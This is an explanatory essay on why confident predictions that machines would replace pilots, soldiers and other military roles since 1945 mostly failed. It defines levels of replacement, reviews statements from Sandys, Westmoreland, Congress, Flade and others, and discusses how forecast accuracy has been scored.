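# Why confident forecasts of removing humans from military roles kept failing

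## What it means to remove a human from a military role

Since 1945, generals, ministers, legislators and technologists have repeatedly forecast that machines would soon replace pilots, soldiers and other trained military people. Many of those machines are now in service, including guided missiles, surveillance drones and guns that automatically fire at incoming rockets, but most of the jobs remain. In 2021 the US Air Force planned to field 295 large drones alongside 1,238 crewed fighters and attack aircraft, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021).

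People who study these failed forecasts explain them in different ways. Some blame unreliable machines, and others blame armed services that protected their most prized jobs. A third group points to law and command, which require a person to answer for a killing. Defence economists tend to point out that the work moved to other people and saved little money. Some hold that the forecasters were wrong only about the date. Testing these explanations requires first defining replacement, because "machines will replace pilots" can mean several things that come true at very different times, or never.

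### Roles and tasks

A role is a job that a trained person holds, such as fighter pilot or tank loader. A task is one piece of work inside a role. A fighter pilot takes off, navigates, watches the sensors, talks to other aircraft, judges whether a radar contact is hostile, fires and lands. A machine can take over one of these tasks while the pilot still does the rest.

*Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016) divides the work of flying military drones by person and by stage of the mission. The people are a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the cameras, an intelligence analyst and a maintainer. The stages range from launch and recovery through transit and surveillance to the use of weapons. This division shows how a role can lose tasks without any new machine. Having separated the stages, Norton could propose that government civilians fly the aircraft during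 launch, landing and transit while uniformed crews continued to handle combat.

It can also keep a task that a machine is able to do. As of 2021 the US Army's larger drones took off and landed automatically, while the US Air Force still posted pilots to forward bases to land similar aircraft by hand, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* describes. (CSIS is a Washington research institute; a drone manufacturer helped to pay for the study.)

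Sometimes the tasks change so much that only the name of the role stays the same. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft won 33 air battles and had to manoeuvre hard for a firing position in only four of them, according to Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*. Sensors and long-range missiles had replaced most dogfighting. Fighter pilots remained, but they had begun to describe their job as that of a "battle manager".

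### Crewed, remotely operated and autonomous

A crewed vehicle has people aboard and an uncrewed one does not. An uncrewed vehicle is remotely operated if a person elsewhere steers or directs it. It is autonomous if it can carry out a stated task without a person directing it at the time.

Whether an aircraft is autonomous can only be judged for a stated task, because the same aircraft may land and hold its course autonomously yet wait for a person to choose the target. Official definitions often don't name the task. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit for the US Congress, reproduces the US Air Force's definition of an unmanned aircraft, which covers flight "under remote control or autonomous programming". The Pentagon's definition of an unmanned aircraft *system*, which Norton cites, even includes the personnel who control the aircraft. General Martin Dempsey, as chairman of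 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, refused to use the word "unmanned" and insisted on "remotely piloted aircraft".

An uncrewed aircraft may still need quite a lot of people. An F-16 fighter usually carries one pilot, while a Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground. CBO attributes 1,260 military personnel to a standardised squadron of twelve F-16s, 1,600 to one of twelve Global Hawks, which are large surveillance drones, and 1,020 to one of twelve Reapers. A drone squadron can therefore involve more or fewer people than a fighter squadron.

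The number of people needed also depends on which units are counted. Within the squadron, the Global Hawk needs fewer people than the F-16, 290 against 420, but its total is higher once supporting units and its share of administration are included. The comparison shows that removing the pilot from the aircraft is poor evidence of a smaller workforce. It cannot show that doing so increases the workforce, because the two aircraft do different work.

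### Five outcome levels

Suppose that in 2000 an army's transport chief predicts that machines will replace its 8,000 supply-truck drivers within fifteen years. In 2004 a driverless truck completes a test course. By 2012 the army has bought 900 of these trucks, and commercial transport companies use them every week. On paved roads the truck steers and brakes by itself, but someone still rides in the cab because the truck cannot change a tyre, check its load, cross a ploughed field or answer a sentry's questions. In 2015 the army moves more supplies than before and employs 8,100 drivers.

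Was the transport chief right? The answer depends on which of five results one takes the prediction to mean.

| Outcome level | What has to have happened | The invented trucks in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine demonstrated | The machine did the work in a trial | True since 2004 |
| Machine fielded | The army bought it in numbers and ordinary units use it | True: 900 trucks |
| Task taken over | The machine normally does a stated task that people in the role used to do | True for driving on paved roads, false elsewhere |
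| Headcount cut | Fewer people hold the role because of the machine | False: 8,100 drivers, up from 8,000 |
| Role ended | The army no longer trains or employs anyone in the role | False |

The chief can cite the first row and a critic can cite the last, and both have their facts right. Many arguments about military automation are like this.

Each level requires different evidence. A test report is enough to establish the first. Showing that a machine has been fielded requires purchase records and some knowledge of who uses it. The US Department of Defense uses a looser definition of fielding than the one in the table. Its directive governing such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a system as fielded once it is available for operational use, even if it is a prototype.

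Headcount is hard to interpret. An army short of money will employ fewer drivers whether or not it owns a driverless truck, so a fall in headcount is not evidence of automation until its cause is known. Comparisons also depend on the unit of measurement. CSIS found that personnel costs for remotely piloted aircraft were in roughly the same range as those for fighters per aircraft, but considerably lower per hour flown, because the drones spend much longer in the air. Similarly, the hypothetical army may be moving more tonnes per driver than in 2000, which is a real gain but not a cut in headcount.

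The levels also don't always occur in order. For example, the army could end the role of military driver without using any machine by handing all its trucks to a civilian contractor.

### In the loop and on the loop

For weapons, the debate about replacing humans is usually about one task, deciding to use force, and the standard terms describe a person's role in that decision. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the usual definitions. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon can fire only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself, but a person watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon needs no human input.

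An armed Reaper clearly has a human in the loop, since a person decides on each shot. C-RAM, a gun that the United States sent to bases in Iraq to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, is closer to the second arrangement. Peter Singer, a writer quoted by Human Rights Watch, says that its operator in practice has only a veto and about half a second to use it. Few operators are willing to overrule the machine in that time. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying habit of continuing to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

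Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, formally keeps a person in the loop because an operator must give the command to fire. But the operator has to decide almost at once for the interception to work, and it is hard to say how much more judgment that person exercises than an operator who can only veto the system's decisions. For this reason, Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. A human's place in the loop can also depend on a weapon's settings. South Korea's SGR-1, an armed sentry robot tested at the border with North Korea in 2010, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

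The US Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once a person has activated it. This includes weapons with a supervisor who can stop them. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared an earlier version of the directive with the "loop" terms and found that a weapon with a human on the loop already counted as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon system" means.

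CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 US directive did not require a human in the loop, although many people believe US rules do. The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much more flexible than requiring a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the loop is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes.

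A forecast that humans will move from "in" the loop to "on" the loop predicts a change in their task but doesn't specify how many of them will be needed. The move eliminates no positions if each operator still watches one aircraft, but it may eliminate many if each watches twenty.

### Missiles and mines

Guided missiles and mines complicate this, because they do things soldiers and pilots used to do, yet most people think of them as ammunition.

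A homing missile steers itself to the target after launch. The Department of Defense treats it as semi-autonomous if the operator has selected the target and uses tactics that make it likely the missile will find only that one. The target can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not "any tank of this model," because that would leave the choice to the missile. The directive doesn't cover mines, although a mine goes off with nobody approving or watching. A mine also does part of a sentry's work, because it can block a stretch of ground all night while the troops sleep.

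Cruise missiles fly long distances on wings and an engine, so almost no boundary separates them from drones. Singer told Scientific American that there was already a "really fuzzy line" between the two. In *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, Schneider (2023) counts torpedoes, missiles and satellites as unmanned systems along with drones. Some of the fuzziness was deliberate. Schneider quotes the rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán, who said that in the early years of the US Air Force its leaders called every missile a "pilotless aircraft" so that the army would not get the project.

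Whether a forecast has come true can depend on what counts as a pilotless aircraft. The prediction that such aircraft will take over the bombing of distant targets has come true for some targets, at the level of the task, if cruise missiles count, because US warships fire them from long range. The prediction does much worse if only drones count. The Congressional Budget Office judged in 2021 that the firepower of American drones was minor compared with that of crewed bombers and fighters.

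A sensible way to identify whom a weapon has replaced is to ask who did its task before. A homing missile takes over some of the aiming from a pilot, who stays in the cockpit. A cruise missile takes over the flight to the target from a bomber crew. Both weapons have replaced people in a task without ending a role.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires a named role, a date and a measurable result. Plenty of well-known statements lack at least one of these. In 2015 the US Navy Secretary, Ray Mabus, described the F-35 as "the last manned strike fighter" that the Navy Department would ever buy or fly. The role and result are clear enough, but without a date, the forecast could be disproved by a new crewed fighter but never quite confirmed. The US Air Force predicted, in a passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component" in a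 wide array of systems. This forecast has a date but names no role and gives no way to measure weakness.

The choice of verb can also make a forecast impossible to disprove. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a briefing for the US Congress by Sayler and DeVine, reports the argument that uncrewed aircraft *could* replace crewed ones in refuelling, air-to-air combat and strategic bombing. This is reasonable as a survey of possibilities, but as a forecast it cannot fail, because "could" allows for the replacement never happening.

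Four more terms are useful for judging many forecasts together. A forecast's *horizon* is the time between when it is made and the date by which it should come true. In the invented example of the truck drivers, the horizon is fifteen years.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the predictions come true. If a forecaster makes a hundred predictions with 90 per cent confidence, about ninety should come true. One failure among them is only weak evidence of poor calibration. A forecaster who says only "soon" or "inevitably" has given no figure to check.

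A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Someone weighing the truck prediction might collect thirty earlier forecasts that a machine would replace some military job. If the role had ended by the stated date in three of them, the base rate is 10 per cent. If somebody had at least demonstrated the machine in twenty-four of them, the base rate for that much weaker claim is 80 per cent. Anyone who uses the 80 per cent to predict that the drivers will be gone by 2015 has confused two outcome levels, demonstrating the machine and ending the role.

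## The forecasts and what happened to them, 1945 to 2026

People who collect old predictions about military machines tend to confuse forecasts of what will happen with goals that somebody intends to bring about and advocacy for what ought to happen. They also often quote versions that omit the original qualifications. Several of the best-known statements since 1945 were much more cautious than their reputation suggests.

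### Hap Arnold's pilotless war, 1945

When the Second World War ended in 1945, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had led the US Army Air Forces through it, remarked that the Americans had won with "a lot of heroes flying around in planes". He said the next war "may be fought by airplanes with no men in them at ...". Whiteman Air Force Base's *Evolution of airpower* includes the quotation and his advice to throw out the lessons of wartime flying and start work on tomorrow's aviation.

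The idea was plausible. Arnold had helped to develop an uncrewed flying bomb during the First World War, and Germany had just fired thousands of V-1s at Britain and Belgium. He also had a stake in it, because the air forces were about to compete with the army and navy for a much smaller budget and for control of missiles.

The next American war began in Korea five years later, and the United States fought it with crewed aircraft. In 1952 the US Navy steered a few old Hellcat fighters, loaded with explosives, into North Korean targets by remote control. This was a demonstration; ordinary squadrons never received the weapon, and it replaced no pilots.

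Arnold said only "may", so none of this refutes him, but he also deserves no credit for the forecast. It would have failed only if he had said "will".

### The Sandys White Paper, 1957

In April 1957 Duncan Sandys, the British minister of defence, published a White Paper, a statement of government policy. It has a reputation for abolishing the pilot. According to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1957*, the government decided that "the days of manned aircraft are drawing to a close".

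The White Paper itself was narrower, as the key sentences quoted in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects* show. Work would go ahead on a ground-to-air missile system "which will, in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain against bombers. The RAF was also "unlikely to have a requirement" for fighters more advanced than the P1, a supersonic aircraft then in development, and work on them would stop.

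Sandys was even more careful in the House of Commons. He said Britain was "unquestionably moving towards a time" when guided missiles would increasingly replace fighters, and ballistic rockets would replace the V-bombers that carried its nuclear weapons. But this "will not happen overnight", he said, and there would remain "a very wide variety of roles" for crewed aircraft. He even encouraged young men to keep joining the RAF as pilots (Hansard, 16 April 1957). A month later the government told the Commons that fighters and ground-to-air missiles would complement each other "for many years" (Hansard, 9 May 1957). The government was very confident about the direction of change but vague about its timing. Sandys asked MPs to read the White Paper as a five-year plan, but he never said the replacement would be complete in five years.

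Sandys's reasoning began with the hydrogen bomb. No fighter could catch a ballistic missile, and even against bombers an air defence would have to be almost perfect to be useful. The Strath Report, an official study of 1955, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties in Britain, according to Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through*, a historian's essay on the White Paper. Sandys concluded that Britain could only deter such an attack. Under the new policy, fighters would defend the bomber airfields but not the cities. The fighter pilot's task was shrinking because the threat had changed, whether or not a British missile could do that task better.

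Sandys had a stake in this conclusion. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had told him to save £100 million. Sandys had also spent part of the war in anti-aircraft units, apparently including a rocket battery, and had chaired the cabinet committee on defence against German flying bombs and rockets. The Oxford historian Norman Gibbs thought the real savings would come from cutting personnel (*Behind Britain's New Defense Policy*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957). Britain had about 700,000 men under arms and planned to have 375,000 after ending conscription in 1962. The 1957–58 defence budget fell only to £1.483 billion, from the £1.7 billion that earlier plans implied.

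The White Paper was an order as well as a forecast. A minister who predicts that nobody will need a new fighter can do a lot to make the prediction come true by stopping work on new fighters. Sandys still held to the policy in December, when an opposition MP asked whether the government had changed the paragraphs in question and he answered that it had not (Hansard, 11 December 1957).

Later writers have exaggerated how much Sandys cancelled. Airminded lists the Avro 720 rocket fighter among the victims, but the Royal Aeronautical Society dates its cancellation to April 1955, two years before his policy. According to the society, three other fighter projects that many publications blame him for ending had also gone by May 1956. The government's list of military aircraft projects abandoned under the policy, in Hansard for 25 November 1957, had three entries: a supersonic bomber, a supersonic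 fighter and a research aircraft. The list leaves out some real losses, such as Hawker's P.1121 fighter, a private venture that nobody had ordered and that lost its chance of a British buyer because of the new policy.

The forecast about fighters reached the second outcome level and part of the third. Bloodhound, a ground-to-air missile, entered service in 1958 and shared air defence with fighters, on and off, until 1991. The P1 became the Lightning and joined its first squadron in 1960. Fighter Command merged into a larger command in 1968, which kept flying fighters. The RAF then bought three more crewed aircraft for air defence: the Phantom, a fighter version of the Tornado, and the Typhoon, so the judgment that it would need nothing beyond the P1 was wrong. The Royal Aeronautical Society attributes the return to fighters to a realisation that they could do more than intercept bombers.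 The number of fighter pilots did fall, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to Bloodhound, because the government had also given up on defending the cities.

The forecast about bombers was much more accurate. In 1969, twelve years after Sandys made it, submarine-launched ballistic missiles took over the V-bombers' main task, nuclear deterrence. The RAF still needed crews for other bombing missions. The last V-bombers flew these into the early 1980s, when the crewed Tornado took them over.

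### Westmoreland's automated battlefield, 1969

General William Westmoreland commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the US Army's chief of staff. In October 1969 he told the Association of the United States Army, a body that brings soldiers and defence companies together, that with cooperation from industry "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield" (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*).

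Westmoreland drew this argument from Vietnam, where the Army had plenty of firepower and helicopters had made it mobile, but it could not find the enemy. It used more and more of its infantry to search. Ground sensors, radars and aircraft could take over much of this work, and the Army had begun field experiments with sensors in mid-1968. Westmoreland expected computers and data links to locate, track and target enemy forces almost at once. Armies have traditionally also needed many troops to pin an enemy in place before destroying it. Westmoreland reasoned that this would matter less if a commander always knew where the enemy was and could bring down fire immediately.

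Westmoreland thought that Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". People who cite the speech as a forecast of war without soldiers usually leave out that he also saw "a continuing need for highly mobile combat forces" to help fix and destroy the enemy, and for skilled individual soldiers in both combat and support units. On a fair reading, he predicted that machines would take over the task of finding the enemy and reduce the number of soldiers needed for another, but not that the infantry would disappear.

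The Army needed money and engineers for all this, and industry was keen. More than 800 contractors attended a briefing on the project in January 1970, and the hosts turned away more than twice as many for lack of space, according to a hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper. The Daily Emerald also complained that the project had no central office, original cost estimate or public timetable, so that nobody could accuse it of running late. Senator William Proxmire put the cost to date at over $2 billion and Senator John Stennis put it at no more than $1.685 billion, but a Senate subcommittee then found that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion.

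American forces used the sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail and around their own bases, and officers told the subcommittee that the warnings had saved lives. But it was hard to tell who had set off a sensor. Major General John Deane testified that he could know only if an acoustic sensor picked up voices and the conversation showed they were the enemy's. Otherwise a commander had to use judgment. False alarms were so common that the military dropped the term and began calling them "non-targetable activations."

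Westmoreland's ten-year forecast period ended in October 1979. By then the Army had sensors and some computers for directing artillery, but no integrated system like the one he had described, and infantry still went out to find the enemy. The Army had shrunk by about half, from roughly 1.5 million soldiers to 760,000, because the war and the draft had ended.

### Two goals that Congress set, 2000

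In October 2000 the US Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that a third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. The targets were in Section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001 (*Public Law 106–398*). The main sponsor was Senator John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

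Later accounts tend to use stronger wording than the statute. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, says that Congress had "mandated" the share of aircraft. A statutory goal has some force because Congress controls the budget, and this one came with $100 million for demonstration programmes and a requirement for cost estimates running to 2030. But it carries no penalty, and it is little evidence of whether anybody expected to reach it.

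The definitions make the goals much smaller than they sound. For the crewed part of the deep-strike fleet, Congress counted only two types of stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2. It added at least 30 uncrewed combat aircraft able to get through fully working air defences, which would be a third of the total if there were 60 crewed aircraft. The goal therefore called for a few dozen uncrewed aircraft, in an air force with well over a thousand fighters. Cruise missiles didn't count, because uncrewed systems had to be recoverable and reusable.

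By 2010 the US Air Force had retired the F-117 and had 20 B-2s left. Ten uncrewed bombers alongside them would have made up a third of the fleet, but the Air Force had no publicly known uncrewed aircraft that met the definition. The Reapers then flying over Afghanistan did not qualify because they could not survive against working air defences. Boeing had, however, flown a suitable demonstrator, the X-45A, in 2002.

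The ground goal applied only to vehicles the Army planned to buy through the Future Combat Systems programme, a planned family of light, networked vehicles. The Pentagon cancelled those vehicles in 2009, so the Army never had the fleet that was supposed to be one-third uncrewed by 2015. The Lexington Institute's *Grand Illusion*, an essay from a think tank partly funded by defence contractors, traces the failure to the idea of replacing heavy armour with better information. Roadside bombs in Iraq cast serious doubt on that idea. As with the aircraft, the technology reached trials. Carnegie Mellon University built an uncrewed six-wheeled vehicle called Crusher for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and drove it across rough country in Army tests, but ordinary units never received it.

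Some legislators wanted to go beyond goals. In 2006 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requiring anyone developing a new crewed system to certify first that an uncrewed one was "incapable of meeting program requirements", according to *senators love robots* (2006), another Military.com post. The committee was advocating a preference for uncrewed systems, not forecasting their adoption. Earlier, in the defence spending bill for 1998, senators on the Appropriations Committee had complained that the Pentagon was neglecting proven crewed aircraft in favour of drones that had yet to deliver.

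### A student's date for the Joint Strike Fighter, 2000

That complaint appears in *Teaching a New Dog Old Tricks*, a paper by John Flade, an Air Force lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College. The Joint Strike Fighter (JSF), which became the F-35, was then being designed, and the United States intended to buy nearly 3,000 of them. Flade (2000) predicted that uncrewed combat aircraft would have "a cornerstone combat capability far exceeding that of the JSF by 2016" and would make the fighter obsolete at the beginning of its service life. Its designers wanted it to stay relevant for forty years, which Flade called "quite impossible".

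The case for removing the pilot was partly that the aircraft could turn more sharply. Pilots in a modern fighter can stand about ten times the force of gravity, but engineers told Flade that available materials would allow fifteen to twenty, enough to out-turn some missiles. Removing the cockpit would also make the aircraft smaller and harder to detect on radar. One DARPA official expected it to cost about $11 million, a third of the price of the Joint Strike Fighter. Lockheed Martin had simulated one person controlling six aircraft. If the enemy shot one down, there would be no pilot to capture.

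Flade was a serving officer with no obvious commercial interest, and the paper carried a disclaimer that its views were his own. His sources were less detached. Much of the optimism came from managers of uncrewed aircraft programmes at DARPA, Lockheed Martin and Boeing. The question of who would commit to firing without a human in the cockpit came from Lockheed Martin's manager for the Joint Strike Fighter, who had his own aircraft to sell.

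The paper is more cautious than its headline claim suggests. Flade noted that drone projects had cost enormous sums despite repeated claims of an imminent breakthrough, and cited the American Aquila and the British Phoenix as spectacular failures. His prediction assumed "the current pace of technological advancement". He expected a human operator on the ground to keep full control of each aircraft for the next ten to fifteen years. He recommended only that the United States be prepared to cut production of the fighter if the flight demonstrations succeeded.

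The demonstrations went fairly well. The X-45A, whose first flight Flade expected in early 2001, took off in May 2002 and dropped a guided bomb in 2004. The programme to turn it into a fielded weapon ended in 2006. The US Navy continued alone and landed a related aircraft, the X-47B, on a carrier in 2013, but then decided that its first large carrier drone should be a refuelling aircraft. In August 2016, the year of Flade's deadline, the US Air Force declared its version of the Joint Strike Fighter ready for combat, and no uncrewed rival was in service.

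### Statements that are still open, 2014 to 2020

General Robert Cone ran the US Army command responsible for training and doctrine. In January 2014 he told an Army aviation conference that the service was considering brigades of about 3,000 soldiers instead of 4,000, with robots making up for some of the missing people. Headlines soon had robots replacing a quarter of American combat soldiers by 2030. Cone was describing an option under study at a time when budget cuts were shrinking the Army, so he had good reason to look for ways of fighting with fewer people. Even the headline version has about four years left to run. No American brigade has yet exchanged a quarter of its soldiers for robots. (Ukraine has since adopted a higher target, a third of its front-line troops.)

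In April 2015, Ray Mabus said that the F-35 "should be, and almost certainly will be" the last of its kind, the strongest wording of any statement on the list. The statement is part advocacy and part forecast. Mabus had a policy to promote, since he announced a new senior post for uncrewed systems in the same speech.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made a more sweeping forecast in February 2020. "The fighter jet era has passed," he told US Air Force officers in Florida, according to Asia Times. He presented this as a forecast and said he did not want such a future. Drones would be autonomous "at a local level", but Musk wanted to keep the authority to destroy anything other than another autonomous drone "with a person in the room". His companies had an interest in automation and military contracts, though neither made fighters or combat drones.

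Taken literally, "has passed" was false in 2020, when every major air force depended on crewed fighters and several were buying more. It could also be read as a prediction, but it gives no date. Michael O'Hanlon, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, had earlier made a similar claim, that "the era of manned airplanes should be seen as over". The Lexington Institute replied that O'Hanlon had spent a decade studying wars against insurgents, who had no air force and few missiles that could shoot down a drone. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it does not settle what happens once drones improve.

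### Crewed fighters in late 2026

The F-35 is still in production, with more than 1,000 delivered. Several older designs are also still being built, including the Typhoon, the French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen.

New crewed fighters are also in development. In March 2025 the US Air Force chose Boeing to build the F-47, which it wants to fly alongside uncrewed wingmen. Britain, Italy and Japan are jointly developing a fighter they hope to have in service by 2035. France, Germany and Spain planned another for about 2040, but a long quarrel between their manufacturers has put that aircraft in doubt.

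The US Navy's F/A-XX project is the most direct test of Mabus's forecast. The Navy wants a crewed aircraft to replace its F/A-18E/F Super Hornet strike fighters, and if it buys one, Mabus will have been wrong. It hasn't taken delivery of any yet, so his forecast remains open, but it looks much less likely to come true than his "almost certainly" implied.

These programmes show that the people funding them expect to need fighter pilots for decades. They don't prove that crewed fighters will still be worth having in 2040, because governments can cancel programmes, as Sandys did, or buy aircraft that turn out to be obsolete.

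### The score

The table shows each forecast's result at its due date, or so far for the two Sandys forecasts, which had no due date. Sandys appears twice because his forecasts about fighters and bombers had different outcomes.

| Statement | Kind | Due | Machine demonstrated | Machine fielded | Task taken over | Headcount cut | Role ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, 1945 | Possibility | Next war (1950) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
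| Sandys on fighters, 1957 | Forecast and policy | No date | Yes | Yes | In part | Unclear | No |
| Sandys on bombers, 1957 | Forecast and policy | No date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Westmoreland, 1969 | Forecast | 1979 | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Congress on aircraft, 2000 | Goal | 2010 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Congress on ground vehicles, 2000 | Goal | 2015 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
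| Flade, 2000 | Forecast | 2016 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cone, 2014 | Option under study | 2030 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Mabus, 2015 | Forecast and advocacy | No date | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Musk, 2020 | Forecast | No date | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Four of these statements had a checkable result and a date that has now passed: Westmoreland's, Flade's and the two goals. By those dates, engineers had demonstrated all four machines, but none was fully fielded, although Westmoreland's sensors came close. None had taken over the task, cut the headcount or ended the role. Without the goals, only two forecasts remain, and these findings hold for both.

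Some of those zeros are not errors. Westmoreland said outright that soldiers would remain, and Congress asked for a third of a fleet to be uncrewed, which would have left crews in the other two-thirds. But all four statements required machines to be fielded, and none of those requirements was met.

The record looks better with the two undated Sandys forecasts included. Of the six machines in that larger set, all were demonstrated, two were fielded, and one took over its task, but the role did not end in any of the six cases. None of the speakers gave a numerical probability, so nobody can work out their calibration.

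These figures should not serve as a base rate, because they come from a selection of famous American and British statements. The statements are famous largely because pilots and infantry still exist, and people remember failed predictions better than successful ones. Even on this list, hardly anyone mentions that Sandys, who is notorious for what he said about fighters, was broadly right about bombers. Some military roles have ended, but few people could name anyone who predicted it. A fairer test would start with a whole body of forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

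## What systematic scoring of military technology forecasts found

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) is the closest thing to a fair test of forecasts about military machines. Kott was the chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They found that forecasts made in the 1990s about the year 2020 were about three-quarters right. They used a very particular definition of "right", which may be why this result seems hard to reconcile with the failures of Westmoreland, Flade and Congress.

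### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare and military technology in 2020. They dropped those that were too vague to check or were about a different date, which left five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of a US Army project called Army After Next, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, who was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it.

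They took 81 statements from these, mostly about ground warfare. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets, and another was that battery-powered battlefield vehicles would not be available. O'Hanlon's book contributed to 33 of the statements, more than any other source.

Ten senior scientists then marked the statements in their own fields. All were civilian Army employees with doctorates and at least 20 years' experience. They used a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true") and gave 637 marks, about eight per statement. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing mark instead of an average, and gave extra weight to whoever knew the field best.

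A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built an actual system that passed its tests, offered the machine for sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption, reasoning that armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon, and that forecasting wars is a separate job from forecasting technology. That is sensible for someone managing a research budget, but it means that a forecast could count as entirely true at the first outcome level, machine demonstrated, even if it never reached the other four.

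The average mark was 0.76. Since 71 of the 81 statements scored either 0 or 1, this is close to the share that came true. By Kott and Perconti's two more generous measures, 81 per cent of the statements were at least half true, and 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The second measure can count a forecast as a success even if the machine it predicted doesn't exist yet.

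Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical things. The 38 statements on sensors, electronic and cyber warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 on weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries, or about once in 29 if half-true statements count as failures. Forecasts about weapons fired at targets in plain view, including several about lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

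### The tank without a crew

One statement from O'Hanlon's book was "A tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned". Of the eight scientists who scored it, six gave it 1, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it 0.

Armies still train and employ tank crews, but the six scientists were not wrong, because their forecast requires very little. An uncrewed mortar would satisfy it, even without an uncrewed tank. The machine need not be autonomous, so a soldier could steer it from the vehicle behind. The forecast would be true even if an army built one machine, tested it successfully and never ordered another.

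The same list includes a tank from Peters's novel that has an uncrewed gun mount and a crew of three in the front of the hull. A scientist could give both tanks full marks without contradiction. Of the 81 statements, the one about Peters's tank comes closest to predicting how many people a job will need. Kott and Perconti left out the five sources' other predictions about how armies would operate in 2020 because these were beyond the scope of the study, though they thought many of them were prescient.

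Summaries of the result can easily leave out its qualifications. Kott (2019), writing for a wider audience in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, said that predictions about military technologies are correct "about 70-80 percent of the time". Kott described the scientists as judging whether predictions "came true", without explaining that a tested prototype was enough for a prediction to count. Kott also argued that people should have seen in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, the cancelled Army programme, was still decades away. So even Kott thinks that accurate forecasts in the 1990s did not stop the Army from making a very expensive forecasting mistake.

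### What other scoring rules give

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much lower success rate for technology forecasts in general. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that about 38 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer-range forecasts did.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 about 2020 has a horizon of 20 years, so the event would have to happen between 2014 and 2026.

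Under this rule, a forecast can fail because the event happened too early. O'Hanlon also wrote, in a book published in 2000, that a drone would carry a laser designator, which marks a target for guided bombs. The US Air Force had fitted designators to a few Predator drones for the Kosovo war in 1999. If 2020 is the predicted date, the forecast fails under this rule, because the event came fifteen years before the period began. Kott and Perconti's rule counts it as a success, because the machine existed by 2020.

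The invented transport chief predicted in 2000 that machines would replace truck drivers within fifteen years. Even with the same events, different scoring rules can give this forecast different results. Kott and Perconti would presumably have shortened it to "a supply truck will operate without a driver" and marked it true. For a fifteen-year forecast, Fye and colleagues would accept an event between the middle of 2010 and the middle of 2019, so the result depends on which event is scored. The first successful test, in 2004, is too early, but the army's purchase of 900 trucks by 2012 would pass. If the event is the end of the driver's role, the forecast fails unless the last drivers leave by 2019.

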